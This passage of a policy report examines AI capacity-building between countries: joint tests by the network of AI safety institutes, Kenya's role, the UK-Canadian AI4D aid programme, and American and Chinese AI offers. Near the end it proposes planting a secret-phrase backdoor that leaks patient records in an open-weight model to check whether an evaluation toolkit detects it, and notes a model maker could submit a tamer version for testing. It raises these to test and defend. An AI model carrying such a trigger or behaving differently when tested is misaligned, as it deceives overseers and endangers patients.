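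Money does not fully explain the division of work either. Canada, like Kenya, has no recorded test runs in any exercise. It translated and analysed Farsi and Cantonese instead, and may have chosen to specialise. Adan and colleagues observe that in the exercise on agents, the leaders' AI judges performed worst in the languages of countries with little control over them. But in the exercise on languages, the AI judge's verdicts differed from people's most often in Japanese, in 18.9 per cent of cases, although Japan was one of the leaders.

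American influence is easier to see in the written guidance. The Network's *Best Practice* repeatedly refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 for details. CAISI had released this draft guide for public comment by February 2026, and NIST said then that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's "ongoing efforts", including the draft. The guidance also recommends two software packages for running tests, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Officials who learn to test this way will become used to British and Singaporean tools, which will make it harder to switch to others.

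Switching to other tools or methods looks easy so far. Moonshot is open-source software that anyone can copy and alter, and most of the advice is ordinary scientific practice. Holding back some questions for the final test, for example, seems unlikely to favour American companies. The commercial benefit may go to firms that sell testing. Britain had 524 firms selling AI assurance in 2024, according to a government study cited in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026). If other countries adopt methods that these firms already use, the firms will find it easier to sell their services abroad. American companies would benefit more if Washington bundled evaluation tools with its AI exports.

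Access to unreleased models would be a stronger source of influence, because an institute with early access can decide which foreign partners to warn about a dangerous capability, and how soon. But the members do not seem to share such access through these exercises. The language tests in the first two exercises used open-weight models. Britain's institute must have had some access to Mythos to check Anthropic's claim about it, but the roles that Adan and colleagues recorded include no case of one member giving another this kind of access.

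Britain has a different kind of advantage as the network's coordinator. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced that Britain would lead in turning the members' discussions into detailed guidance. A coordinator can propose the next subject and prepare the first draft, and the others may accept a reasonable draft rather than write their own. When the UK government announced the appointment, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "shape the global future of AI". But the resulting document relies more on American guidance than on British, so either Britain did not use the position to promote its own methods or it thought the American ones were good enough.

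CAISI is the most direct about national aims. NIST announced that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network and for approaches that reflect "gold-standard measurement science". These aims need not conflict, because if American developers can use one set of tests in ten markets, they save money and the other members get comparable results. An agency may also mention national interests in a press release to please its own government. The statement proves that CAISI has a national aim, but not that this aim changed what the members agreed on.

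To show that the United States put its own interests ahead of good measurement, one would need a case in which the two conflicted and the other members followed the Americans. Early drafts, objections and votes might reveal such a case, but the Network's guidance gives only the final wording and does not record who proposed what. On the published evidence, the United States has had a large influence on the Network's methods, but nobody has shown that this influence made them worse or that another member gave up something it wanted.

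### What Kenya gives and gets

Kenya has been a member from the start. Its special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo, represented it in San Francisco, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Each of the two later reports lists four Kenyans among its authors.

Kenya's work grew between the two exercises. In the first, Kenya scored answers and wrote the analysis of Kiswahili, and in the second it also wrote the ten fraud tasks. France was the only other member outside the leadership to contribute new tasks. This gave Kenya some say in what the Network treats as a risk, although fraud was already on the list and the Kenyan tasks made up only about 6 per cent of the set.

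In return, Kenya got experience, credit as a co-author and evidence about how models behave in a language its citizens use. As far as the published documents show, Kenya did not run a model itself. Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform. Four members outside the leadership contributed substantially to designing the exercise on agents, and Adan and colleagues found that Kenya was the only one of the four with no recorded test runs. They stress that the missing record does not prove Kenya ran no tests, and that Kenya may have agreed to the division of work.

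Adan and colleagues conclude that Kenya gained little independence, in part because they found no documented right for it to repeat the tests on agents or reuse the material. The lack of such a right matters less for the language exercise. Vij and colleagues note that the test sets are public, and both models had open weights, so a Kenyan team with the staff and computing power could repeat much of that work without asking Singapore. If Singapore withdrew, Kenya would lose the partner that runs the tests but keep the software, the questions and what its staff had learned. Kenya's dependence on Singapore is therefore fairly limited, and a modest computing budget would reduce it more than another invitation to take part.

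Whether Kenya has a working institute depends on the definition. Adan and colleagues credit it with a permanent evaluation team and a mandate lasting several years, but found no documented computing power of its own. The government's plans suggest that the institute's status is less settled. In July 2026 it published a draft AI policy under which a Kenya AI Safety Institute "will also be created", as Ogada (2026) reported in *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans’ data*. The ministry invited comments on the draft from 21 July to 4 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy opened consultation* (2026). According to Techpoint Africa, the institute would test models, attack them deliberately to find weaknesses, compare their performance and track incidents.

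The most likely explanation is that a small team has represented Kenya under the institute's name since before the government firmly established it. The team has clearly done useful work, but in the summer of 2026 the law meant to put the new safeguards into force had not yet passed, and the team had no known means of testing a large model by itself. Reformers in many countries have set up bodies that have the right name but can do little. Kenya's case is partly the reverse, because the team was working before the institution was complete. Membership in the network may have helped the team survive and win a place in the draft policy, though no published evidence establishes whether it did.

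### The systems that the Network does not test

A more basic criticism is that these institutes test the wrong things for poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who write for the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, argue that AI safety institutes concentrate on the most advanced models and on dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Meanwhile, governments in Latin America, Africa and Asia already use simpler systems to allocate welfare, guide medical care and identify children at risk. Researchers have counted 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published independent audits or assessments of working systems across these regions in ten years.

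One of their own audits examined a model that a Latin American government used to score 3.9 million children each month and suggest which of them local offices should help first. The model was supposed to detect violations of children's rights, but it predicted whether a child would enter a programme that separated children from their families, because this was the outcome it could predict best. Its advertised score of 0.94, where 1 would be perfect, measured how well it ranked all children by risk. At the alert threshold, it missed about one in four of the children who were later separated. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

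Some criticism of the Network is careless. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count eleven members, although the official documents list ten, and treat the International AI Safety Report as the Network's own work, although a separate group of experts wrote it. They also exaggerate when they say the institutes examine only the most advanced models. The joint exercises covered fraud and privacy, and in July 2026 Singapore's institute published advice on testing whole AI systems in realistic conditions. Galdon Clavell is also president of an international association of algorithmic auditors, as the paper discloses, and auditors would benefit if funders followed the paper's advice to pay for more audits. The paper is still right on its main point, that the members have published no joint test of a welfare, health or credit system in actual use.

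The Network's defenders can reply that a common method is useful well beyond the models the Network tried it on. The child-welfare model is a fair test of that reply. The Network's *Best Practice* tells evaluators to define what they want to measure and to check that the test measures it. An official who followed this advice with the model would soon have noticed that separation from the family is not the same as a violation of rights. *Best Practice* also advises evaluators to choose statistics that suit their purpose, which should have drawn attention to the children the model missed rather than to the 0.94.

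The guidance does not help beyond that point. It is written for an evaluator who can put questions to a language model and choose from existing benchmarks. No benchmark exists for one ministry's database of families, so an auditor would have to build a test, and the guidance does not explain how. It has no method for comparing a system's errors between groups, such as indigenous and other children. It also cannot give an auditor access to a system. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that the authorities refused access when Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana.

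The reply is stronger for services built on language models, such as the chatbots that give farming advice in Kenya. Much of the guidance applies to them directly, but it contains nothing specific on testing in different languages, although the members had agreed in February that evaluators should consider this and their own exercises had shown why. Under the guidance, evaluators should check AI judges against human scores on a representative sample, but this would reveal the problem with Kiswahili only if the sample included Kiswahili. The guidance also lacks advice on what evaluators with little money should do first. According to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, France's institute has since suggested that evaluators identify the decision the test is meant to inform and start with a small test to see whether a larger one is worthwhile.

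Kenya will soon need guidance on checking high-risk AI systems. Ogada reports that under the draft policy, Kenya's institute would check these systems for bias, security and compliance with ethical standards before organisations introduced them widely. They would include some of the systems that Galdon Clavell and Magaard worry about. The Network plans to write about agents next, which suits members whose companies are building them. That work would also be useful to Kenya, since fraudsters will use agents there as elsewhere, but it will be little help to a Kenyan official who has to decide whether a bank's lending software treats applicants fairly.

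## Official records: development aid for AI policy and research

Joint testing is most useful to governments that already have testers. Development aid can start earlier, by paying for the researchers and advisers a country needs before it can write AI rules or interpret test results. AI4D, the British and Canadian programme that funds the African Hub in Cape Town, is a good case to study because FCDO has published a detailed review of its first year.

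### What the money pays for

AI4D has a budget of £63.6 million up to March 2029, of which Britain is providing £53 million. The rest comes from Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in developing countries and manages the programme day to day. According to AI4D's *About*, IDRC and Sida, the Swedish aid agency, had already put 20 million Canadian dollars into a first phase in 2020, three years before Britain announced its part at the Bletchley summit.

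In the first year, 86 per cent of FCDO's budget for the programme went on research and its dissemination, which covers grants and outside consultants. By April 2025 FCDO counted 12 laboratories at public universities in 11 African countries, ten of them with British support. It listed two of those ten, in Nigeria and Ethiopia, as "soon to be established", so only eight were already in place. Even eight would meet a 2030 target in the government's digital development strategy, as quoted in *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?* (Vota, 2026). In October 2025 the UK government presented the Cape Town hub as the twelfth laboratory, although FCDO had already counted 12 without it in April.

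Three policy hubs work more directly with governments. One in Senegal covers West and Central Africa, one in Kenya covers East Africa, and one in South Africa covers Southern Africa. The laboratories mainly train researchers, but governments have started asking them for advice too.

Only part of the programme's £63.6 million can be counted as aid for AI safety capacity-building. Policy and governance make up 46 per cent of the programme's overall score, though the score's weights aren't shares of spending. The rest covers datasets, students and applications, including a chatbot about HIV for young Kenyans and a system that identifies mosquitoes by the sound of their wings.

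The Cape Town hub fits the description best. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* describes it as the first AI4D laboratory dedicated to policy and governance. The university leads it with the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank. *About the Hub*, by the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, describes plans that include two honours courses on AI safety, workshops on attacking models to find their weaknesses, free online courses for the other AI4D laboratories, and a curriculum in "AI diplomacy" for African policymakers. The plans also include 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student.

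Twenty students are not many for a continent, though the online courses could reach more people. The work these students can do after graduating depends partly on equipment. In the UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026), ministers promised an AI4D computing hub for African "innovators" at the same university. If safety researchers can also use it, they could run the kind of test that Kenya's team has so far left to Singapore.

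### From a grant to a national policy

Aid agencies call their account of how spending should produce results a "theory of change". For AI4D's policy work it has four steps:

1. IDRC gives grants to local researchers, who study the risks of AI and ways to govern it.
2. The researchers publish for officials, meet senior policymakers and involve them in the research.
3. Governments enact AI policies and regulations that are safe, inclusive and suited to local conditions.
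4. These rules produce a responsible AI "ecosystem" that improves people's lives.

The programme controls the first step and has considerable influence over the second. Ministers and parliaments decide the third. The fourth also requires someone to enforce the rules, which the theory barely addresses. FCDO lists as an assumption that policies based on local evidence "will lead to a more responsible and inclusive AI ecosystem", but does not list the inspectors, budgets or courts that would make this happen. A country could therefore complete the first three steps and still have a policy that changes nothing, a familiar result in research on institutions copied in form only.

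### What earned the A+

FCDO distinguishes outputs, which are what a programme produces, from outcomes, which are the changes those outputs are meant to bring about. The A+ is a score for outputs. The output on helping researchers reach policymakers scored highest, with an A++ based on six measures.

| Measure, April 2024 to March 2025 | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Policymakers involved in research | 20 | 66 |
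| Publications aimed at policymakers | 9 | 13 |
| Engagements with senior policymakers | 22 | 22 |
| Events supported | 10 | 27 |
| Times others sought out African institutions' expertise | 20 | 67 |
| New policies or regulations informed by AI4D evidence | 11 | 11 |

The first four rows count activity, and the last comes closest to measuring a result. FCDO originally classed the last two rows as outcomes but reclassified them during the year because, it said, AI4D's money contributed strongly to them. Elsewhere in the same review, however, FCDO writes that it made no substantive changes to the outcome indicators. Reclassifying them probably didn't affect the grade, because the programme had comfortably beaten three of the other four targets. But it left the policy outcome with only one measure, the number of countries that improve their score on the Global Index on Responsible AI, and no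 target for the year.

Some of the targets were too easy. Grantees produced 19 working papers and conference papers against a target of ten, and FCDO recommended more realistic targets. Outsiders could not check how FCDO had chosen the targets because the results framework had not yet been published. The programme's lead and manager also led the review, and a colleague responsible for the team's portfolio checked its quality. The A+ is therefore the team's assessment of its own work, though this does not make the figures wrong.

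FCDO credits grantees with a part in six national strategies and the African Union's continental strategy, but it describes that part in increasingly strong terms over the course of its review. It first says the grantees "were consulted in the drafting", two sentences later that they "contributed to drafting", and near the end that they "played a significant role". Attending one meeting counts as being consulted, whereas a significant role in drafting presumably involves writing or changing some of the text. FCDO does not identify any provision that a grantee proposed.

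The six strategies are therefore good evidence that AI4D's researchers have access to governments. They are poor evidence that the researchers changed what governments decided, because some of the six countries might have adopted much the same strategy without them.

The same funders have backed more demanding tests for AI products. FCDO put £1 million into a £2.75 million alliance that pays for experiments on which AI tools have real effects in Africa and Asia. Evaluators can't randomly assign national strategies, but they would learn more from comparing successive drafts with grantees' advice, or from asking officials what they would have written without it, than from counting meetings.

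### The index as a measure of success

The Global Center on AI Governance, which compiles the index, presented the second edition in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. The edition compares 135 countries on their AI policies and the implementation of those policies, the work of civil society, and wider conditions. The Center hired one local expert in each country to collect the evidence, which came to more than 68,000 data points.

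AI4D funds the measure of its own success. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* acknowledges grants from IDRC and FCDO under the programme, with some additional money from the Canadian government and a Latin American development bank. The think tank that compiles the measure also receives AI4D money for its work from Cape Town to improve AI governance.

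The arrangement is less suspicious than it sounds. IDRC and Canada's foreign ministry began the index in 2022, before Britain was involved. The scores also suggest that the compiler was not trying to please its funders, since Africa, where AI4D has done most of its work, has the lowest average of any region, at 22 out of 100 against about 35 for the world.

The index has more serious faults as a test of AI4D than its source of funding. National frameworks in the Global South covered an average of 2.5 responsible-AI topics in the first edition and 4.7 in the second. Policies were spreading so fast that many countries would probably have improved without AI4D.

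The second edition's timing is also awkward because it covers November 2023 to September 2025, while the current phase of AI4D started in April 2024 and spent its first year mostly on setting up. The Cape Town hub opened two days before the period ended. The Center also changed its method to separate the existence of a policy more clearly from its implementation, and this change alone might move a country's score.

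It is hard to assign credit for Nigeria's rise in the Responsible AI Index. allAfrica's *Nigeria Ranks First in Africa, 38th Globally in Responsible AI Index* (2026) reports that the country rose 42 places to 38th in the world and first in Africa. Nigeria's minister attributed this to deliberate efforts to build a responsible AI ecosystem. AI4D grantees had contributed to Nigeria's strategy, but the country's AI4D laboratory did not yet exist in April 2025. The minister and FCDO could each claim the result, and the index cannot establish how much either contributed.

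The other scores show no simple pattern. Six African countries score above the world average. They include Nigeria, Kenya and Ghana, but not the other three countries whose strategies grantees helped to draft, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. South Africa is not among the six although it has a laboratory, a policy hub and the compilers of the index. Egypt and Morocco are among them, although neither is listed as having an AI4D laboratory. The scores measure each country's level rather than its improvement, so they don't prove that AI4D failed. A fair test would score both years by the same method and compare countries that started from a similar position, with and without the programme.

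The figures on implementation are more useful for judging risk. African frameworks cover one of the index's topics in 170 instances, but the framework is legally enforceable in only 21 per cent of them. Governments have implemented about a fifth of the frameworks on topics grouped under ethics and sustainability. The Global Center on AI Governance also cites documented cases of "unacceptable-risk AI" in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda, where AI4D grantees worked on the national strategies. These strategies may be too new to have prevented such uses, but the cases show why FCDO should track what governments do with AI as well as what they publish about it. FCDO expects to report its first result from the index in the 2026/27 review.

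The index could also give donors influence, since it is a way to spread standards without attaching conditions to grants. The Center based its indicators on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. A government that wants to rise in the ranking therefore has a reason to write its policies in those terms. The pressure is mild, and UNESCO's membership is far broader than the OECD's.

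### Local expertise or paid influence?

AI4D's part in the six strategies may mean either that the programme gave local experts the time and evidence to be heard by their own governments, or that Britain and Canada are shaping other countries' policies through people they pay.

The programme's history supports the first reading. Canada and Sweden had set its direction before Britain joined, and grantees told the reviewers that there had been "no major change in overall direction" since, though they had a reason to be polite because they were talking to their funders. Some grantees also have other backers. The laboratory at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana has worked with Google and won €1.03 million from the French embassy. A laboratory with several funders can more easily ignore any one of them, though Google and France have interests of their own.

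The same laboratory provides evidence for the second reading. Its principal investigator contributed to Ghana's AI strategy and receives separate money from FCDO's office in Ghana to deepen the laboratory's policy work. In West Africa, AI4D funds Niyel, a Senegalese advocacy firm, as its policy hub. FCDO writes that Niyel ensures governments understand the global context and "respond to positive global pressure", an odd task for a programme that has local leadership as one of its principles. FCDO does not explain whose pressure it means or who decides that it is positive.

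Donors have changed some of the work. FCDO and IDRC strengthened the programme's requirements on gender and disability, hired consultants to help grantees meet them, and redesigned a scholarship scheme when few disabled women applied. Grantees were most interested in gender and disability training when it was directly and technically relevant to their work, which suggests that some of it did not meet a need they felt. People whom AI systems often serve badly benefit from the changes, but it is hard to see what Britain gains in votes, markets or standards.

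Funding may influence who gets heard more than what anyone thinks. FCDO says relatively few African institutions can absorb such grants, and that governments increasingly turn to AI4D's laboratories. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) shows how small the circle is. Its authors come from the Global Center on AI Governance, the University of Cape Town, the Ghanaian university, Niyel and, in one case, IDRC, and they include Adan and Wiaterek, who studied the Network's joint tests. These people may well be the best qualified to write an African agenda, and they list their affiliations openly. But an African researcher with different views and no grant has a harder time reaching a minister.

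On balance, the evidence fits the first reading better, although the funders help choose which local experts are heard. Establishing the second reading would require an example of a provision that favoured Britain or Canada, that grantees had proposed, and that the host country's government would not otherwise have wanted. FCDO's review contains no such example.

### Who sets the priorities

AI4D's funders control it through an executive committee made up of one senior official from FCDO and one from IDRC. The committee approves the programme's plans and budgets and decides how much risk it may take. The programme consults its partners and has changed course on their advice, but no African or Asian government or university has a seat on the committee.

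As part of its expansion into Asia, the programme launched an observatory in February 2026 that is meant to inform AI policies and regulations across South and South-East Asia. LIRNEasia's *AI4D Archives* lists four organisations that run it: LIRNEasia itself, a think tank based in Sri Lanka; the JustJobs Network; EngageMedia; and the East-West Management Institute. The East-West Management Institute also helps to carry out the Global Index, according to AI4D's *Global Index on Responsible AI*, so one organisation will both advise on policy and help to measure it, as in Cape Town.

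Another British programme, FCDO's *Ethiopia Artificial Intelligence (EthiopiAI) Programme*, is more explicit about whose goals it serves. It supports the spread of AI "for the UK's development and growth objectives in Ethiopia". It provides technical assistance to public bodies to improve results across Britain's plan for the country, in areas such as health care and education. Ethiopians may well want these improvements too, but the programme's description puts the British plan first, whereas AI4D's official description starts with African institutes doing research to inform their own countries' policies.

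In its annual review, FCDO justifies AI4D on development grounds and claims no commercial benefit for Britain. But it lists joint announcements at the G7 summit in Italy and the AI summit in Paris among the programme's achievements, so it places some value on visibility. A ministry would also normally explain its motives in the business case it approves before spending the money, not in a yearly review.

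Britain's wider research policy is more explicit about influence. FCDO's chief scientific adviser, John Edmunds, calls science "a strategic asset" in the UK government's *Global Research and Technology Development approach paper 2026*, saying it can help Britain shape the international environment to suit its long-term interests and values. The paper still gives development as the main purpose of the research portfolio, which could reach £1 billion by 2030. Vota could not confirm whether AI4D is part of that portfolio, because FCDO has not published which budget funds the programme. But FCDO's *Launching AI for development science breakthroughs*, which announces a newer programme in the portfolio, cites AI4D as evidence of Britain's "established leadership". FCDO evidently values the reputation AI4D brings, whatever its original reasons for funding it.

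Vota notes that the approach to development FCDO published in July 2026 has three spending priorities (humanitarian aid, health, and climate and nature) and that digital technology is not among them. The UK government presumably does not see AI aid as one of its main instruments of influence.

Canada offers the clearest case of a donor's interests limiting recipients' choices. Its public research funders cannot fund researchers affiliated with institutions on a government list of "Named Research Organizations", drawn up on national security grounds. IDRC applies the rule to its own grants, so it may have to turn away institutions in Asia whose staff have such ties. By April 2025 it was studying publication records to find out how many researchers in the region the rule would affect. A university in Asia that wants AI4D funding may have to give up a research partner, though Canada may have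 sound security reasons for the rule.

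## Official records: the American and Chinese offers

AI4D mainly pays for research. The American and Chinese governments offer training along with technology, and both want to change how other countries build and govern AI. The table compares their offers as they stood in early December 2026. The American column draws mainly on the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). The Chinese column draws on China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) and on *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European office that follows standards policy in China.

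| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Extend American leadership in AI; reduce reliance on adversaries' technology | Narrow the gap in AI between countries |
| Contents | Packages of hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications; volunteers who help to use them | Data, computing power, open-source software, applications and training; joint projects through WAICO |
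| Who may take part | American-led groups of companies sell; foreign governments and companies buy | Any state may join WAICO |
| Main condition | Volunteers go only to countries that buy through the programme | WAICO's members sign its founding agreement |
| Money | Priority referral to American public lenders, with no guarantee of a loan | China Daily's summary of the 2026 plan gives no budget |
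| Safety content | Cybersecurity required, training optional | General commitment to safe and trustworthy AI |
| Results | 33 packages selected | 37 signatories by early August |

### American packages and their buyers

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. The order's aims, as quoted by the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, include worldwide adoption of American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models" and "continued technological dominance". A country could adopt the technologies, standards, and models without becoming safer, so Washington is openly seeking influence in the strict sense.

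Between April and June 2026 the Department of Commerce invited companies to form consortia and propose "full-stack" packages. Each package must cover five layers: hardware such as chips and servers, systems for preparing data, AI models, cybersecurity, and applications in fields such as farming or health care. An American company must lead each consortium. Normally, at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should be American, and a model's owner should be at least 51 per cent American. Consortia may not have members from "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China, or use open-weight models developed there.

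Foreign companies may join, but they can be the main supplier of hardware or models only in exceptional cases and only in their home country. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, gives the example of Mistral, a French AI company that could provide the model in a package for France but not in one for Senegal.

The department judges each proposal by the American national interest, without a scoring formula. It told applicants that they would generally have a stronger case in markets where American diplomacy could influence a buyer's choice between American technology and a competing product from a country of concern. It did not ask whether the buyer's officials could supervise the technology or how much harm a failure might do. A donor concerned only with safety would have asked those questions first. The programme therefore looks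 like export promotion that may include some capacity-building, and its founders have described it mainly as export promotion.

Selected packages receive help such as introductions to foreign officials, faster review of export licences and referrals to public lenders. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that broadly supports the programme, estimates that the two main lenders have about $305 billion to commit over six years for energy, transport and everything else they finance. The largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. Washington can't direct an industry of that size with loans, so its diplomats and its control over export licences probably matter more.

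Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official called this three times the expected number. Former officials had expected far more, according to a Politico account that GPPi cites. The number of applications is a poor measure in any case, because companies have little to lose by asking for free diplomatic support.

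On 16 November 2026 the department named 33 consortia. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026) reports that 19 companies lead them, some of them more than one. By then the programme had become the American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). A second route opened on 30 November for companies pursuing a particular deal. These companies need to supply only the layers the buyer wants.

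A consortium can be selected without winning a contract, and even a contract would not prove that the programme had worked. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Such deals are hard to identify. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that Salesforce, which leads one of the consortia, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. If Salesforce sells to one of those governments again, the programme may have contributed nothing. A sale in a country where a Chinese supplier had been about to win would be much better evidence that the programme had worked.

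The same caution applies to a deal with Qatar. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement to allow exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars. The agreement's "Super Intelligence" label does not make it a result of the exports programme, and American companies were already expanding quickly in the Gulf. IFP had advised the government to spend its limited resources in contested markets such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia instead.

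IFP's proposed measures of success include how soon data centres start operating, how fully customers use them, whether customers renew their contracts and how much private money public lending attracts. These are sensible measures for an export programme, but a programme could do well on all of them while its buyers remained unable to find a dangerous fault.

### Volunteers who come with a purchase

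The Tech Prosperity Corps is the part of the American offer that most resembles traditional aid. It is a branch of the Peace Corps, the US agency that sends volunteers abroad. The US plans to send up to 5,000 volunteers and advisers over five years, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. According to the Peace Corps' *Tech Prosperity Corps*, a country can receive them only if it already hosts the Peace Corps, buys AI through the exports programme and asks for the help.

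Volunteers need a STEM degree or similar work experience. Most would stay for 12 to 27 months, including three months of training. In one of the agency's invented examples, a country buys an AI system that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients and helps with diagnosis. Volunteers fit it into a hospital's routines, train the staff, adapt it to the local language and help to write rules on data and privacy. Helping to write the rules is safety work, and adapting the system to the language could be too, if the volunteers check how it performs in that language, while the other tasks help with adoption.

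Research on conditional aid helps explain why this design may succeed where many donors fail. A signed purchase meets both of Bourguignon and Gunning's requirements for a condition, since Washington can verify it in advance and the buyer cannot easily undo it. Washington never needs to threaten to withdraw a volunteer, because the buyer has already done what Washington wanted. But the condition only secures a sale, and does not make the hospital test its new system before using it on patients.

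Cravens (2026), in *The Trump administration wants Peace Corps volunteers to promote AI tech companies*, calls the scheme "corporate shilling" and objects that its help goes only to customers of companies the Commerce Department has endorsed. Cravens, who has worked on technology projects in development, doesn't object to volunteers helping communities adopt technology, which they have done for years. Cravens also calls AI tools "notoriously unreliable". That is too sweeping, but the objection to tied help doesn't depend on how well the tools work. Meicen Sun, a political scientist quoted in MIT FutureTech's *The Peace Corps is recruiting volunteers to sell AI to developing nations* (2026), expects the volunteers to act as "on-the-ground promoters" in markets where China leads in marketing.

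The scheme is easier to defend when volunteers help after a purchase than when they advise on what to buy. No country has to ask for volunteers, and a hospital that has paid for a system is better off with staff who can use it. But volunteers also help governments identify where buying AI would do the most good. In the Peace Corps' education example, they look for gaps in services, and their findings inform which applications the country buys. Engineers from the supplying companies may mentor these volunteers, who may later apply for jobs at the same companies, so they have reasons to recommend another purchase. The agency could reduce this conflict by letting volunteers advise a ministry to buy nothing, or to buy from a competitor.

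The agency said service could begin in the autumn of 2026, after the first sales. The department did not name the first packages until mid-November, so the volunteers have had almost no time to achieve anything.

### Testing a seller's models with the seller's tools

IFP has proposed adding more safety content to the packages. In a submission it first sent to the Commerce Department in December 2025, it recommended "sovereign evaluations toolkits", which would let a buyer's own officials test American models. IFP thinks some governments hesitate to adopt these models because they suspect the companies of overstating the models' abilities and have no impartial way to check.

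A toolkit would combine software for running ready-made tests and computers that can host the model inside the buyer's country. Standard tests would check, for example, whether the model helps with chemical or biological weapons, or whether prompts can bypass its safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Others would check whether it complies with the country's laws.

Companies will not hand over the weights of their closed models, the numbers that make up a model, because anyone who had them could copy the model. To get around this, IFP proposes confidential computing, in which a chip protects data even while processing it. The company would load its model into the protected part of the machine, and officials could then ask the model questions and record the answers without seeing the weights. The hardware could also help confirm that the country later uses the same model that officials tested, since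 a seller could otherwise submit a more careful version for testing.

This would be a real improvement for a country that can now read only a company's own reports. But the tests' independence would also depend on who chooses the questions and how the answers are scored. A buyer that runs only the supplied questions lets the seller, or the American government, decide what counts as a fault. The standard tests concentrate on weapons and jailbreaks, while a health ministry may be more worried about incorrect dosage advice in Hausa. The ministry could add its own questions, but writing good ones takes skill that the Network's guidance does not yet teach. If the toolkit scored answers with an AI judge like those in the Network's joint exercise, it would also repeat those judges' errors in languages such as Kiswahili.

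The buyer would also have to trust an American chip to identify correctly which model it was running, and few governments could verify this themselves. Even a sound test is of little use unless the contract lets the buyer publish the result, reject the model or demand a repair.

A country could check a supplied toolkit without building its own. Its staff might train an open-weight model to reveal patients' records whenever a message contains a secret phrase, then see whether the toolkit's tests detect the fault. They could also run the same questions through Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot. If the scores agreed, the origin of the software would matter much less. Neither check would find a danger that nobody had written a question about.

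A buyer can therefore test a seller's models fairly independently with the seller's tools, provided it can inspect the tools, change the questions and compare the results with another source's. Otherwise the toolkit is closer to a sales demonstration. IFP openly wants partners to build trust in American models "over competitor models", and it notes that toolkits aligned with CAISI's standards would export those standards along with the technology. These aims give the seller reasons to provide a kit, but also a reason to avoid tests on which American models do badly.

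The Commerce Department does not require toolkits, and its call for proposals lists "workforce-training or capacity-building components" as optional. The required security layer covers protection from attack, which is valuable but different from testing whether a model behaves dangerously without being attacked.

### China's plans and the training they promise

China bases its offer on its 2024 UN resolution on capacity-building. It then added an action plan and a Group of Friends at the UN, which it co-chairs with Zambia. China makes its case on grounds of fairness. Wan (2026), in *推进人工智能能力建设国际合作* ("Advancing international cooperation on AI capacity-building"), quotes President Xi Jinping's call to prevent a new historical injustice in AI. Wan is a researcher at Beijing Normal University, and the article appeared in the Communist Party's main newspaper, so it is good evidence of the official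 argument but no evidence of results.

China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, issued the latest plan with other departments on 17 July 2026, during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. China Daily's summary lists five of the plan's eight areas: better data, access to computing power, open-source development, wider use of AI, and training. The summary mentions security only as a quality of the open-source "ecosystem" that China hopes to build with others.

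China has also promised 5,000 training places over five years. The United States will send up to the same number of volunteers, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because each volunteer might train dozens of people or nobody.

In Wan's proposal, China would help countries move from short courses abroad to permanent teaching at home, through joint degrees, seminars and practical work. It would set up centres for regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, with separate courses for officials, people in industry and young people. Wan lists the core skills as using, maintaining and updating the technology, developing new versions and adapting it to local needs, but does not include testing for dangerous behaviour.

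The article mentions safety elsewhere, but only briefly. One sentence near the end recommends helping countries develop ethical guidelines, risk assessment methods and regulatory tools suited to their own conditions, and an earlier clause mentions the risks of biased algorithms. Wan gives far more space to infrastructure, skills and industrial uses. Published aims don't show how teachers divide their time, and a course on maintaining a medical system might well cover its failures. But on this evidence, safety is a small part of what China intends to teach.

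The American offer is no better on this point. Its only compulsory safety component is cybersecurity, and the volunteers' main task is to get people to use the products. Kenya probably learned more about testing models by scoring a few hundred answers in Kiswahili than it would from most of the training in either offer. China at least lists risk assessment among the things recipients should learn. On the American side, CAISI's project on standards for AI agents, which the White House announced alongside the volunteers, could eventually give buyers standards to test agents against.

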